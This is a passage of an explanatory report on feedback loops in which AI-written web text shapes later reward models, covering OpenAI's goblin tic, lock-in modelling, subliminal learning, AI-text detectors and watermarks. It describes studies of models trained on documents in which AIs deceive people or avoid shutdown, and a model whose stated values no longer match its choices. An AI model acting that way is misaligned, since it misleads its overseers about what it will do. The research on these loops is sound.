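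A developer can partly make up for the delay without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers resemble the current policy's. This works only if the old data contain such answers.

Noisy votes are a smaller problem than votes that are consistently wrong about a habit. Votes on whole answers can create the same link between a habit and quality that Hahm and colleagues built into their model, and the link can matter even if it appears in only a little of the data. When they mixed comparisons that all favoured one word into an ordinary dataset, 5% was enough to amplify the word about as much as a fully skewed dataset had. Forum votes would be less uniform, with some favouring a habit and others opposing it, so they would partly cancel out.

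Web text also helps because it comes from many writers. In the linear proof, the reward model kept a wrong weight because its data contained only one policy's answers. A forum has answers by people and by other companies' chatbots as well, including useful answers without maxims and answers with maxims that aren't useful. A reward model that learns from all of them can separate usefulness from maxims, unless most chatbots use maxims and also write the better answers.

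The same mixture makes foresight less useful to any one developer. If 20 companies' chatbots each write 5% of the text from which the next reward models learn, each company has about a twentieth of the influence it would have in a closed pipeline. Its own steering term is therefore small, although the combined effect of all 20 is not. A company also could no longer estimate errors from successive reward models, because scores would change for many reasons unrelated to its own answers.

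Restarting the policy is also less effective when the feedback passes through the web, because the new base model may be trained on a crawl that contains the old policy's text. If that policy wrote 30% of the answers in the crawl, the new base model would use maxims in 13% of its answers instead of 10%. Training with the same bonus would then raise the share to 25%, compared with 20% after a clean restart.

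## How does a small quirk become permanent?

Text that an old policy wrote can carry that policy's habits into the next model. In the best-documented case, several generations of OpenAI's chatbots came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the habit developed and why it outlasted the first attempts to stop it.

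### A reward that favoured goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar in conversation, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked the team to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look alarming at the time, because a word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

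The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in answers using the "Nerdy" personality, an option that instructed the chatbot to be playful and to use language to undercut pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", on average about 78 times as many per answer as other responses. OpenAI took this as evidence against a general internet trend, which should have spread more evenly.

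The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI did not publish how much higher those scores were.

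The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins grew by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The formula for the ideal policy treats each prompt separately, so it predicts that a habit should not grow where it earns no reward. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit rewarded in one setting can also grow in others.

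The habit could also spread through reused data. Developers often use a model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Some of the rewarded outputs mentioned goblins, so a model trained on them would mention goblins more often, including in outputs that developers might reuse later. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

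OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans talk of the creatures it lists and all other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Such an instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model's parameters.

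This loop ran through OpenAI's internal training data, not the web. The evidence is strongest for the first step, because OpenAI measured the reward's preference directly. The role of the fine-tuning data is less certain. GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from the goblin examples found in that data, but OpenAI reported no comparison with a model trained without them. Its account also ends before any model was trained entirely after the fix, so it can't show whether removing the reward and filtering the data were enough.

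### How a one-time error can lock in

If a habit fades once its original cause is gone, removing the faulty reward is enough. Whether the habit fades may depend on how far it has already spread. The following model, made for this report, illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that 1% of human texts contain some tic and that readers are indifferent to it. A reward model gives the tic a bonus of r points by mistake, and developers train a policy with τ = 1. By the formula for the ideal policy, the share of AI texts with the tic is

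f = σ(logit(0.01) + r), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The next reward model learns from a mixture in which AI systems wrote a share λ of the text. The tic is more common in this mixture than in human text by λ × (f − 0.01). The reward model mistakes the excess for approval and gives 0.2 points for each percentage point of it:

r′ = 20 × λ × (f − 0.01).

The table follows two starting bonuses when λ = 0.5.

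| Round | Bonus, starting at 4.3 | AI texts with the tic | Bonus, starting at 4.5 | AI texts with the tic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.30 | 43% | 4.50 | 48% |
| 1 | 4.17 | 39% | 4.66 | 52% |
| 2 | 3.85 | 32% | 5.07 | 62% |
| 3 | 3.11 | 18% | 6.06 | 81% |
| 4 | 1.75 | 5% | 8.02 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2% | 9.59 | 99% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1% | 9.83 | 99% |
| 7 | 0.01 | 1% | 9.85 | 99% |

The bonus has two stable values, zero and one near 9.85, with a threshold near 4.4 between them. Readers are indifferent to the tic at both values. The original mistake affects only the starting bonus, so if that bonus was above the threshold, developers will not undo the damage by later deleting the faulty comparisons. By then, the tic appears often enough in the newer text to sustain itself.

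A bonus of 4.4, the threshold here, would be a very large mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it means that people would choose the text with the tic in 99 of 100 otherwise similar pairs. But the threshold is lower if the policy is more responsive. Dividing τ, the bonuses and the factor of 20 by ten leaves every percentage in the table unchanged but lowers the threshold to 0.44, which corresponds to a preference of only 61 in 100.

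A habit locks in more easily if it is already common in human writing. If 10% of human texts contain the habit instead of 1%, and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 0.26. The first reward model's bonus for maxims, 0.41, would then be enough to lock them in.

A lower AI share makes lock-in harder. Below a λ of about 0.38, the only stable point is zero. A rising AI share can't start the tic by itself, because a small bonus shrinks at any value of λ. But once the tic has locked in at λ = 0.5, cutting the AI share to 0.4 only lowers the bonus to 7.5. Cutting it to 0.35 removes the tic, but slowly at first. The bonus is still 4.7 after five rounds, then falls to 0.4 over the next three.

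The figure of 0.38 depends on the invented factor of 20, so it is not a safety limit for the real web. With a factor of 40, the limit would be 0.19. The rule that turns frequency into reward is also an assumption. The next reward could instead be an implicit reward, calculated as the tic's log-odds in the mixed text minus its log-odds in human text. With τ = 1, the tic would then fade from any starting bonus, because mixed text always contains it less often than the policy's own text does. Lock-in therefore requires a reward model or a policy that exaggerates what is in the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models do exaggerate some features, such as jargon, but nobody has measured how large this effect is in a full loop.

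### Why linear theory misses the threshold

In the linear cases, a single number b determined what happened to a bonus of any size. In the illustration, the slope of the curve that maps r to r′ takes the place of b, and it changes with r. The slope is 0.1 near zero, so a linear forecast based on small errors would have each round remove 90% of any bonus. For a bonus of 4.5, that forecast gives 0.45 after the next round, but the actual value is 4.66.

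The slope is small near zero because a rare tic stays rare even if its odds double. It is also small near the upper stable point because almost every AI text already has the tic. The slope reaches 2.5 when about half of AI texts have the tic, which is where a change in the bonus has the largest effect.

Hardt also covers some nonlinear responses, but only those where the best new prediction is a linear function of the deployed one plus a constant. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues allows curved responses, but requires its ratio to stay below one for every pair of models, including those far from the current model. Farina and Perdomo point out that a stable point still exists for any finite ratio above one. There may then be more than one stable point. In the illustration, the slope stays below one everywhere only if λ is below 0.2, so the convergence theorem gives no guarantee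 between 0.2 and 0.38, even though the tic would still disappear.

A locked-in quirk can also look like a real preference. At the upper stable point the slope is only 0.05, so small disturbances die out quickly. A developer who fitted Hardt's linear equation to such disturbances would get a human signal of about 9.3 and a feedback strength of 0.05, and would conclude that readers strongly prefer the quirk, even though the true human signal is zero. To discover the error, the developer would have to make a large change, such as removing most instances of the quirk from the training data.

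### An error that every model learns afresh

Some errors last without any feedback from models. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) investigated "vegetative electron microscopy", a technical-sounding phrase that means nothing. It seems to have first appeared when software digitizing two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later it appeared in the English text of two Iranian papers, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

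The researchers gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers compared what they knew of the models' training data and judged Common Crawl the most likely source. By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers, and it had become more common in the 2020s.

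This is good evidence that an error in web text can survive through several generations of models, but weaker evidence for a loop. The faulty scans may still be online, so each new model could learn the phrase from them even if no AI system had published it. The test also used passages from the papers where the error began, which makes models more likely to recall the phrase than they would be in ordinary use. AI-assisted papers may have added more copies, but the tests on models don't measure how many.

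In the linear theory, the faulty scans act like a small human signal that never goes away, although no one intended it. Such a quirk has no threshold, and it would return even after developers removed it from one model. Filtering out the phrase would stop it, but as Snoswell and colleagues note, a keyword filter would also remove articles that explain the error.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

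Filtering a model's output for words may miss part of what the model passes on. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

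Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated this step to see whether the trait lasts. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, to prefer owls. These teachers mentioned owls in every answer when asked for an animal. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the same model, trained only on number lists that its predecessor had written. The first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation did so in 21.1%. The original model, without any of this training, mentioned owls in none of 300 answers.

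The decline also slowed. The researchers measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction of the teachers' activity. After ten generations, the shift was still 0.575 times the teacher's shift. If it had kept shrinking at the average rate of the first few student generations, it would have been about 0.49. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait eventually disappears or levels off.

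A model can also keep the trait without showing it. When the researchers removed the standard instructions used throughout training, none of the tenth-generation models mentioned owls, but the internal shift remained. Adding that shift to the untreated model made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the instructions.

These results come from favourable cases. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers because most of their output passed the filter. Another teacher preferred owls just as strongly but wrote mostly words instead of numbers, so the filter removed most of its output and its lineage lost the trait.

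Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. Most such experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was strongest with a medium number of added parameters and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. The effect also depended on context. One set of student models mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when given the instructions from their training, but in only 13% without instructions. The untreated model mentioned wolves in 9%.

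Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* when they trained all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. LoRA is therefore not strictly necessary, though the result may not carry over to large chatbots. They also tested whether teacher and student need the same base model. With the same base, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both initial parameters and the order of pretraining data, only 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

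The effect is therefore a bigger concern for a company that trains successive models from one base than for the open web, where many different models and people contribute text. Even within a company, the experiments overstate the risk in one respect, because the students learned only from the teacher's numbers. The experiments also tested preferences, mainly for animals, rather than verbal tics. Still, they give OpenAI a reason to check new models for goblins as well as confirming that its filter removed the word.

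### What makes a quirk fade or last?

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, compared several ways of training models on their predecessors' output. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they called "bliss". In one set of experiments, they trained a fresh copy of the original model each round to imitate the previous model's text. The traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough examples, bliss stayed at about the same level for 20 rounds.

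That steadiness fits Hardt's analysis of language models with λ = 1, in which imitation alone doesn't change how common a habit is. When the models wrote free-form documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs, and mostly stopped growing when the researchers used more examples per round. Growth was also hard to reproduce in the chat experiments. When the researchers repeated one case of growing optimism ten times with new random seeds, optimism never grew. Flattery grew in five of ten repeats, but in none once the researchers also retrained the first model.

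Preference training gave a different result. In each round, the researchers trained the latest model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's, then started the next round from the newly trained model. Optimism and bliss grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. When every round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly vanished. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting the policy limits over-optimization. However, the experiment assumed that people always prefer the newer model's style and did not test whether they do.

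A quirk is therefore more likely to last if something keeps rewarding it and each model builds on the last. OpenAI's training rewarded the goblin quirk until the company removed that reward, and the reused outputs could have a similar effect to building on an earlier model. The owl preference declined. No reward favoured it, and each generation started from a fresh copy.

Quirks also fade because people notice them and react. When traits grew under plain imitation, the text usually became so bad that anyone would have noticed, and the most optimistic model wrote almost nothing but rows of emojis. Under preference training, answers stayed fairly coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. A developer who checks only for overall quality could miss a trait growing this way.

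People had noticed "delve" before its use in podcasts fell, and OpenAI's employees joked about goblins before the company traced them. Both are single words, so they are easy to search for. Ending an answer with a maxim can't be found by searching for a particular word, and readers who don't mind it have little reason to complain, so it could become far more common before anyone thought to count it.

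## Is the whole loop running today, and how could its strength be measured?

Measuring how often a habit appears on the web can show that it is spreading, but not that a reward model caused the spread or that the next reward model has learned it, so each step of the loop needs separate evidence.

| Step | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model overrates a habit | Direct | Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests on jargon, and OpenAI's audit of the reward that favoured goblins |
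| Training makes the policy use the habit more | Direct | OpenAI's account, and the counselling model of Baldo and colleagues |
| The habit reaches the web | Direct for AI text in general, indirect for habits that a reward favoured | Detector studies and word counts |
| The text enters later training data | Indirect | Developers train on web crawls that contain AI text, but rarely publish what their filters keep |
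| Training text changes a later model's leanings | Direct for language models, indirect for reward models | Experiments that add chosen text, and the comparison of base models by Christian and colleagues |
| A later reward model scores the habit higher because AI text spread it | Absent | None |

No published study appears to compare reward models built on older and newer crawls, or to follow one habit from a reward model to the web and into a later reward model. The full loop is therefore plausible but undemonstrated. Even if every step is real, the total effect could be tiny, because the effects of the steps multiply. If each of four steps passed on half of any change in a bonus, b would be about 0.06 and quirks would fade almost at once.

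One result is weak evidence that the missing step could happen. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models scored eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Regardless of the preference data they had trained on, reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. They may favor familiar text, and training on a web crawl full of chatbot answers would make the chatbots' style more familiar.

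### Adding chosen text to pretraining

The closest controlled evidence concerns language models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was extra documents that other language models had written. In one set, AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations, and in the other they behaved badly, for example by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one good and one bad option. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

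| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the extra documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, on about 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the bad option in 34% of the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about good behaviour. Tendencies from pretraining can therefore persist through a realistic amount of preference training.

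But the model trained on text about bad behaviour ended up behaving better than the one with ordinary pretraining, so extra text doesn't always push a finished model in the expected direction. Each condition also had only one training run. The documents were far more concentrated than examples of a verbal habit on the web, with about 2,800 for each covered scenario. They also described how AI systems behave, whereas a forum answer that ends with a maxim displays the habit without describing it.

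Text that people spread online for their own purposes can also change a model's outputs. Fortune (2026) reported on research showing that several commercial models, including GPT-4o, could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. Further training on just 6,400 state-scripted news examples made Llama 2 13B give a more Beijing-friendly answer than before nearly 80% of the time. These results support the link from published text to models, though no reward model had shaped the text.

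Later training can also override what a model learned earlier. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a game in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. The model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking it what it values would not have revealed the change.

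If reward models respond in the same way, a few hundred comparisons between texts that differ only in whether they end with a maxim might be enough to remove the extra reward for ending with one. Ordinary preference data contain few such pairs, however.

### Models that give another model's name

Some chatbots claim to be another company's chatbot. The LessWrong post *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* cites user reports that GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models, identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude. *Some models don't identify with their official name* gives similar examples, including a Qwen model that corrected itself after naming Google. At first sight, this looks like chatbot text from the web entering the training data of newer models.

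The rival explanation is distillation, in which developers train one model directly on another's answers. The name could then pass from model to model without appearing on a web page. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is one company's allegation against its competitors, but distillation on that scale could easily explain a wrong name.

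The wrong names that models give for their developers don't establish whether they were trained on other models' output. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to make models misidentify themselves, and most then named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as their developer. Those companies' chatbots are attractive to distil, but people also write about them a great deal, so the models could have picked up the names either way.

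An older study, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), found this kind of confusion in 7 of 27 models. The researchers attributed it to hallucination, because the models' answers differed too much from those of the models they claimed to be. That difference is evidence against wholesale copying, but not against some distillation or against the models having learned the names from web text. In one case the researchers cite, Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin. Chinese web text explains this more easily than Google distilling Baidu's model.

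Even proof that a model learned a name from the web would be evidence for only part of the loop, because the model could have learned it without any reward model favouring it. Distillation, however, can pass on habits that a reward did favour. This route is shorter, and filtering web pages would not block it.

### Estimating b from three models

If the human signal s and the feedback strength b stay constant, both can be calculated from the scores of three successive reward models. Hardt proves this from the retraining equation, next score = s + b × present score. For example, if three successive models score a trait at 1.0, 1.5 and 1.75, the second increase is half the first, so b is 0.5. Substituting b into the equation gives s = 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.0.

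1. The score rises by 0.5 and then by 0.25. Subtracting one round's equation from the next cancels s, so each change is b times the one before. This gives b = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.
2. The human signal is then s = 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.0.
3. The stable score is s/(1 − b) = 1.0/0.5 = 2.0.

A developer could therefore calculate where the loop is heading before it gets there. With many texts, b is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin when each text's second change is plotted against its first. Estimating b separately for each trait is safer, because a single figure would hide differences such as the one between accuracy and flattery. The scores also need a common zero, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't provide, so the developer would track the difference in score between two versions of a text, one with the trait and one without.

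The method fails if the environment changes between rounds. Suppose there is no feedback, but readers' own approval of the trait is 1.5 when developers fit the second model and 1.75 when they fit the third. The scores are again 1.0, 1.5 and 1.75, and the method again gives b = 0.5. Hardt shows that when the environment changes, the second change in score is the sum of three parts, which three scores can't separate: the new b times the first change in score, any change in b times the oldest score, and any change in s.

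Small shifts can cause large errors in these estimates. If b is 0.5 but s rises from 1.0 to 1.2 before the third model, the third score is 1.95 instead of 1.75. The method then gives b = 0.9 and a stable score of 6.0, while the true stable score is 2.4. A fourth model offers a partial check. If nothing has changed, it should score the trait at 1.875, although several changes could cancel out and produce the same number.

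Old text on the web causes a different error by making the estimate of b too high. Suppose, as in the example from Brown and colleagues, that only a quarter of the data responds to the current model each round and the rest stays the same. With a true b of 0.2 and a human signal of 0.2, the method would give b = 0.8 and s = 0.05. It would still give the correct stable score, 0.25, because old text slows the loop without changing where it ends. A high estimate of b from web data may therefore mean only that the web changes slowly.

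### Errors that carry over between rounds

Each reward model learns from a limited sample, so its scores contain random error. In the example, errors of only 0.05 could change the scores to 1.0, 1.45 and 1.80, which would raise the estimate of b from 0.5 to 0.78 and the estimated stable score from 2.0 to 3.0. The problem gets worse as the loop settles, because b is then estimated from the ratio of two very small changes.

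Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out how to put valid margins of error on retrained models. An error in one model affects the data for the next, so part of it carries over. For a single score in the linear model, the variance follows

next variance = b² × present variance + variance from the new sample.

If each new sample adds the same variance, the total variance settles at 1/(1 − b²) times that amount. The typical error is then 1.15 times the error from the newest sample alone when b = 0.5, and 2.3 times when b = 0.9. At b = 0.9, a 95% interval that ignored the carried-over error would contain the true value about 61% of the time.

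In Gao and colleagues' simulated loan market, ignoring the carried-over error made almost no difference when feedback was mild, but made the intervals unreliable when it was stronger. A 95% interval from a single round of training also contained the stable point much less than 95% of the time, though it was accurate for the model that one round produces. Zhang and colleagues extended such intervals to several developers who affect one another's data, and proved that under certain conditions no other regular method is more precise in large samples.

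These results require the same strong convexity as the convergence theorem, so they don't apply directly to whole neural networks. Gao and colleagues have a more practical idea, which is to measure the feedback by deploying slightly altered versions of a model, changing one parameter at a time, and comparing the data that follow. This is infeasible for billions of parameters, but a developer who cares about maxims needs to vary only one bonus.

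### An experiment with dated crawls

A first experiment could test whether pretraining on AI-written text changes what a reward model favors, the step for which there is no evidence. Researchers would pretrain identical models on web crawls from before and after 2022, turn each into a reward model with the same preference pairs, and compare how much extra reward they give to habits that chatbots overuse.

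Much of the material for such a test already exists. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) released twelve models with yearly data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens with the same recipe. These would be enough for a pilot, but the web contained much less AI text in 2024 than it does now, so a full test needs new models trained on crawls from 2026. It also needs several training runs per crawl, because two reward models can differ by chance.

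The test texts would be matched pairs, such as the same answer with and without a closing maxim, em dashes or flattery. Other pairs would differ in features that chatbots don't overuse. Suppose the bonus for maxims rises from 0.20 to 0.35 between the old and new crawls, while bonuses for the comparison features rise by 0.05 on average. The rise specific to maxims is then 0.15 minus 0.05, or 0.10.

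AI text is only one possible cause of such a rise, and the design has to deal with several others.

- Topics change. Researchers can sample both crawls so that they have the same mix of subjects, kinds of site and page lengths.
- Crawlers change which pages they visit, and a crawl date is not a writing date. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that only about 30% to 40% of addresses in the crawls it used were new. Comparing pages that first appeared before and after 2022 would give a sharper contrast than comparing whole crawls.
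- Filters change too, and a quality filter trained on recent pages could favour recent style. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, processed 114 monthly crawls, from May 2013 to July 2024, without using later data to clean earlier months.
- People's taste and writing may really have changed. Using the same preference pairs keeps the judgements constant, but not the human writing in the crawl. Comparing several years before 2022 would show whether the bonus was already rising.

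None of these controls fully separates AI text from human writing that has come to resemble it. To separate the two, researchers could add known AI text to an old crawl, replacing human text on the same subjects. They could also remove suspected AI pages from a new crawl and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random pages. Detectors miss some AI text, so the removal test would probably understate its effect.

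Researchers could also estimate b by adding text, without needing the environment to stay constant. Suppose they train one policy with a maxim bonus of 0.20 and another with 0.60, then add equal amounts of each policy's text to separate copies of the same crawl. If the next reward models give maxims bonuses of 0.15 and 0.25, a difference of 0.40 between the policies has led to a difference of 0.10 between the reward models, so b is 0.25. Any change in topics or taste affects both copies equally and cancels out. Researchers would need to test several bonus sizes and several shares of AI text, because a quirk that fades when it is rare may sustain itself once it is common.

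This estimate leaves out the readers, whose votes may also respond to what they have read. Measuring their response requires random assignment. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) assign predictions at random to test whether the predictions change outcomes, because otherwise the cases that receive different predictions already differ in other ways. A chatbot company could similarly show more maxims to a random half of consenting users, then ask both halves to choose between matched answers with and without a maxim.

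Detecting weak effects requires large samples. By Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula, detecting a shift from 50% to 60% in such choices takes about 190 choices per group, while a shift from 50% to 51% takes about 19,200. At those sample sizes, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly twice as many choices. A shift of one percentage point corresponds to only 0.04 points of reward, but it could matter if it recurred in every round.

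## Which provenance practices would weaken or break the loop?

A developer can weaken the loop without first measuring it. A developer who knows where data came from can lower the AI share λ by leaving out AI-written text, lower the feedback strength b by not reusing a model's own scores as evidence of quality, or measure the human signal s better by collecting judgements that people made themselves.

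Changing λ often changes b, because some of the feedback comes from how common AI text is. With s = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the bonus for maxims settles at 0.20. Halving b lowers it to 0.13, and removing the feedback entirely lowers it to 0.10. Changing λ or b cannot correct an error in s.

### Filtering out text that looks AI-written

An AI detector scores each text, and a developer can drop every text above a cutoff. The benefit depends on the detector's recall R (the share of AI texts it catches) and its false-positive rate F (the share of human texts it wrongly flags). The AI share after filtering is

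λ(1 − R) / (λ(1 − R) + (1 − λ)(1 − F)).

Suppose AI systems wrote 500 of 1,000 texts, R is 0.6 and F is 0.01. The filter removes 300 AI texts and 5 human ones. AI systems wrote 200 of the remaining 695, so λ falls from 0.50 to about 0.29. The invented tic could sustain itself only above a λ of about 0.38, so it would fade.

Detection error rates on the real web vary widely. The open detector that Visokay and colleagues used wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, although they had set its cutoff to give 1% on test data. Its recall was 72%, so filtering with it would lower an AI share of 33% to about 13%. On pages that mix English with another language, it wrongly flagged 28.5%, apparently because site templates set it off, so filtering would discard more than a quarter of the human text. On pages without English, its recall was 36%, so filtering would lower the AI share only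 from 17% to about 12%, even with few false positives.

The amount of computing required is manageable. The detector processed about 30 texts per second, and an average crawl contains 1.59 billion pages long enough to test. At that speed, one machine would need 20 months to test them all, and a hundred would need about six days. The same company's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, but the company charges for it by the word.

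Running both detectors helps less than their separate error rates suggest, because they tend to miss the same texts. On one test set, the open detector missed 28% of AI texts, and the commercial one missed 36% of those. About 10% of AI texts got past both, compared with 13% past the commercial detector alone. If their errors had been independent, less than 4% would have got past both. Bestvater and colleagues found that the open detector and an earlier version of the commercial one agreed on 96% of pages, but most of these were pages both classified as human-written. If the two flagged equally many pages as AI-written, the published agreement figures imply that each flagged only about 63% of the pages the other flagged.

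Rewritten text is harder to detect. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had open-weight models write their own versions of 1,800 human texts and rewrite both those versions and the human originals. The table shows the recall of the two best of five detectors at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| A model wrote it | 91% | 94% |
| A model wrote it and then rewrote it | 78% | 83% |
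| A person wrote it and a model rewrote it | 31% | 15% |

If half of a corpus were human text that a model had rewritten, these detectors would lower that share only to 41% or 46%. Such text can still spread a verbal habit because its phrasing comes from a model.

Detectors that learn from AI-edited examples can do better. In Visokay and colleagues' tests, the open detector flagged 94% of texts that people co-wrote with a model, while Binoculars flagged 34%. But models typically wrote about three-quarters of the words in those texts, so the result may not hold for light edits.

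*GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) found another kind of error. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but judged essays by American schoolchildren accurately. If non-native speakers wrote 10% of the human text in a corpus, a filter that removed 61% of their writing and 1% of everyone else's would cut their share to about 4%. The filter would lower λ but distort s, because the remaining text would underrepresent non-native speakers. Newer detectors may make fewer such mistakes, but a developer would need to test them on each group of writers.

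### What the detector misses

The formula gives the number of AI texts left, but not which ones. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that two commercial detectors often classified the output of pretrained models as human, but not the output of the same models after instruction tuning. The paper concludes that detectors pick up on traces of that tuning. Undetected AI text is therefore unlikely to be a random sample of all AI text.

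This can help or hurt. Suppose AI systems wrote half the corpus, a quirk appears in 20% of their texts and 1% of human texts, and the detector's overall recall is 60%.

- If it catches 80% of the AI texts with the quirk and 55% of the others, the quirk appears in only 10% of the AI texts that remain. Its excess over human writing, across the whole corpus, falls from 9.5 to 2.6 percentage points.
- If it catches 30% of the AI texts with the quirk and 67.5% of the others, the quirk appears in 35% of those that remain. The excess rises slightly, to 9.8 points, even though λ has fallen to 0.29.

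A developer should therefore count known habits before and after filtering. Detectors may catch words such as "delve" well and closing maxims badly.

The detector should also run before any processing that changes the wording. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested whether paraphrasing every document before scoring it would stop people from disguising AI text, but this made detection worse. The probability that a randomly chosen AI text scored above a randomly chosen human one fell from 95% to 81%, because the paraphraser overwrote traces of the original author.

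### Watermarks

When several next words would do equally well, a language model normally picks one at random. A watermarking system instead chooses using numbers calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. This leaves a pattern that readers can't see but anyone with the key can test for, whatever the model's writing habits.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. The key gives each candidate word a number u between 0 and 1, and the model chooses the word with the highest u^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and a u of 0.5, and "grey" has a probability of 40% and a u of 0.7. Their scores are 0.31 and 0.41, so the model writes "grey". Over many contexts with these probabilities, the model still chooses "grey" 40% of the time.

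To test a text, the key holder recalculates u for each word and adds up −ln(1 − u). Each word in unmarked text adds 1 on average. In marked text, a word chosen from two equally likely options adds 1.5 on average, because the system tends to pick words with high u. A 200-word text would score about 200 without a watermark, give or take 14, and about 300 with one if every word were such a choice. If only one word in ten were, the marked text would score about 210, which is too close to 200 to show whether it has a watermark.

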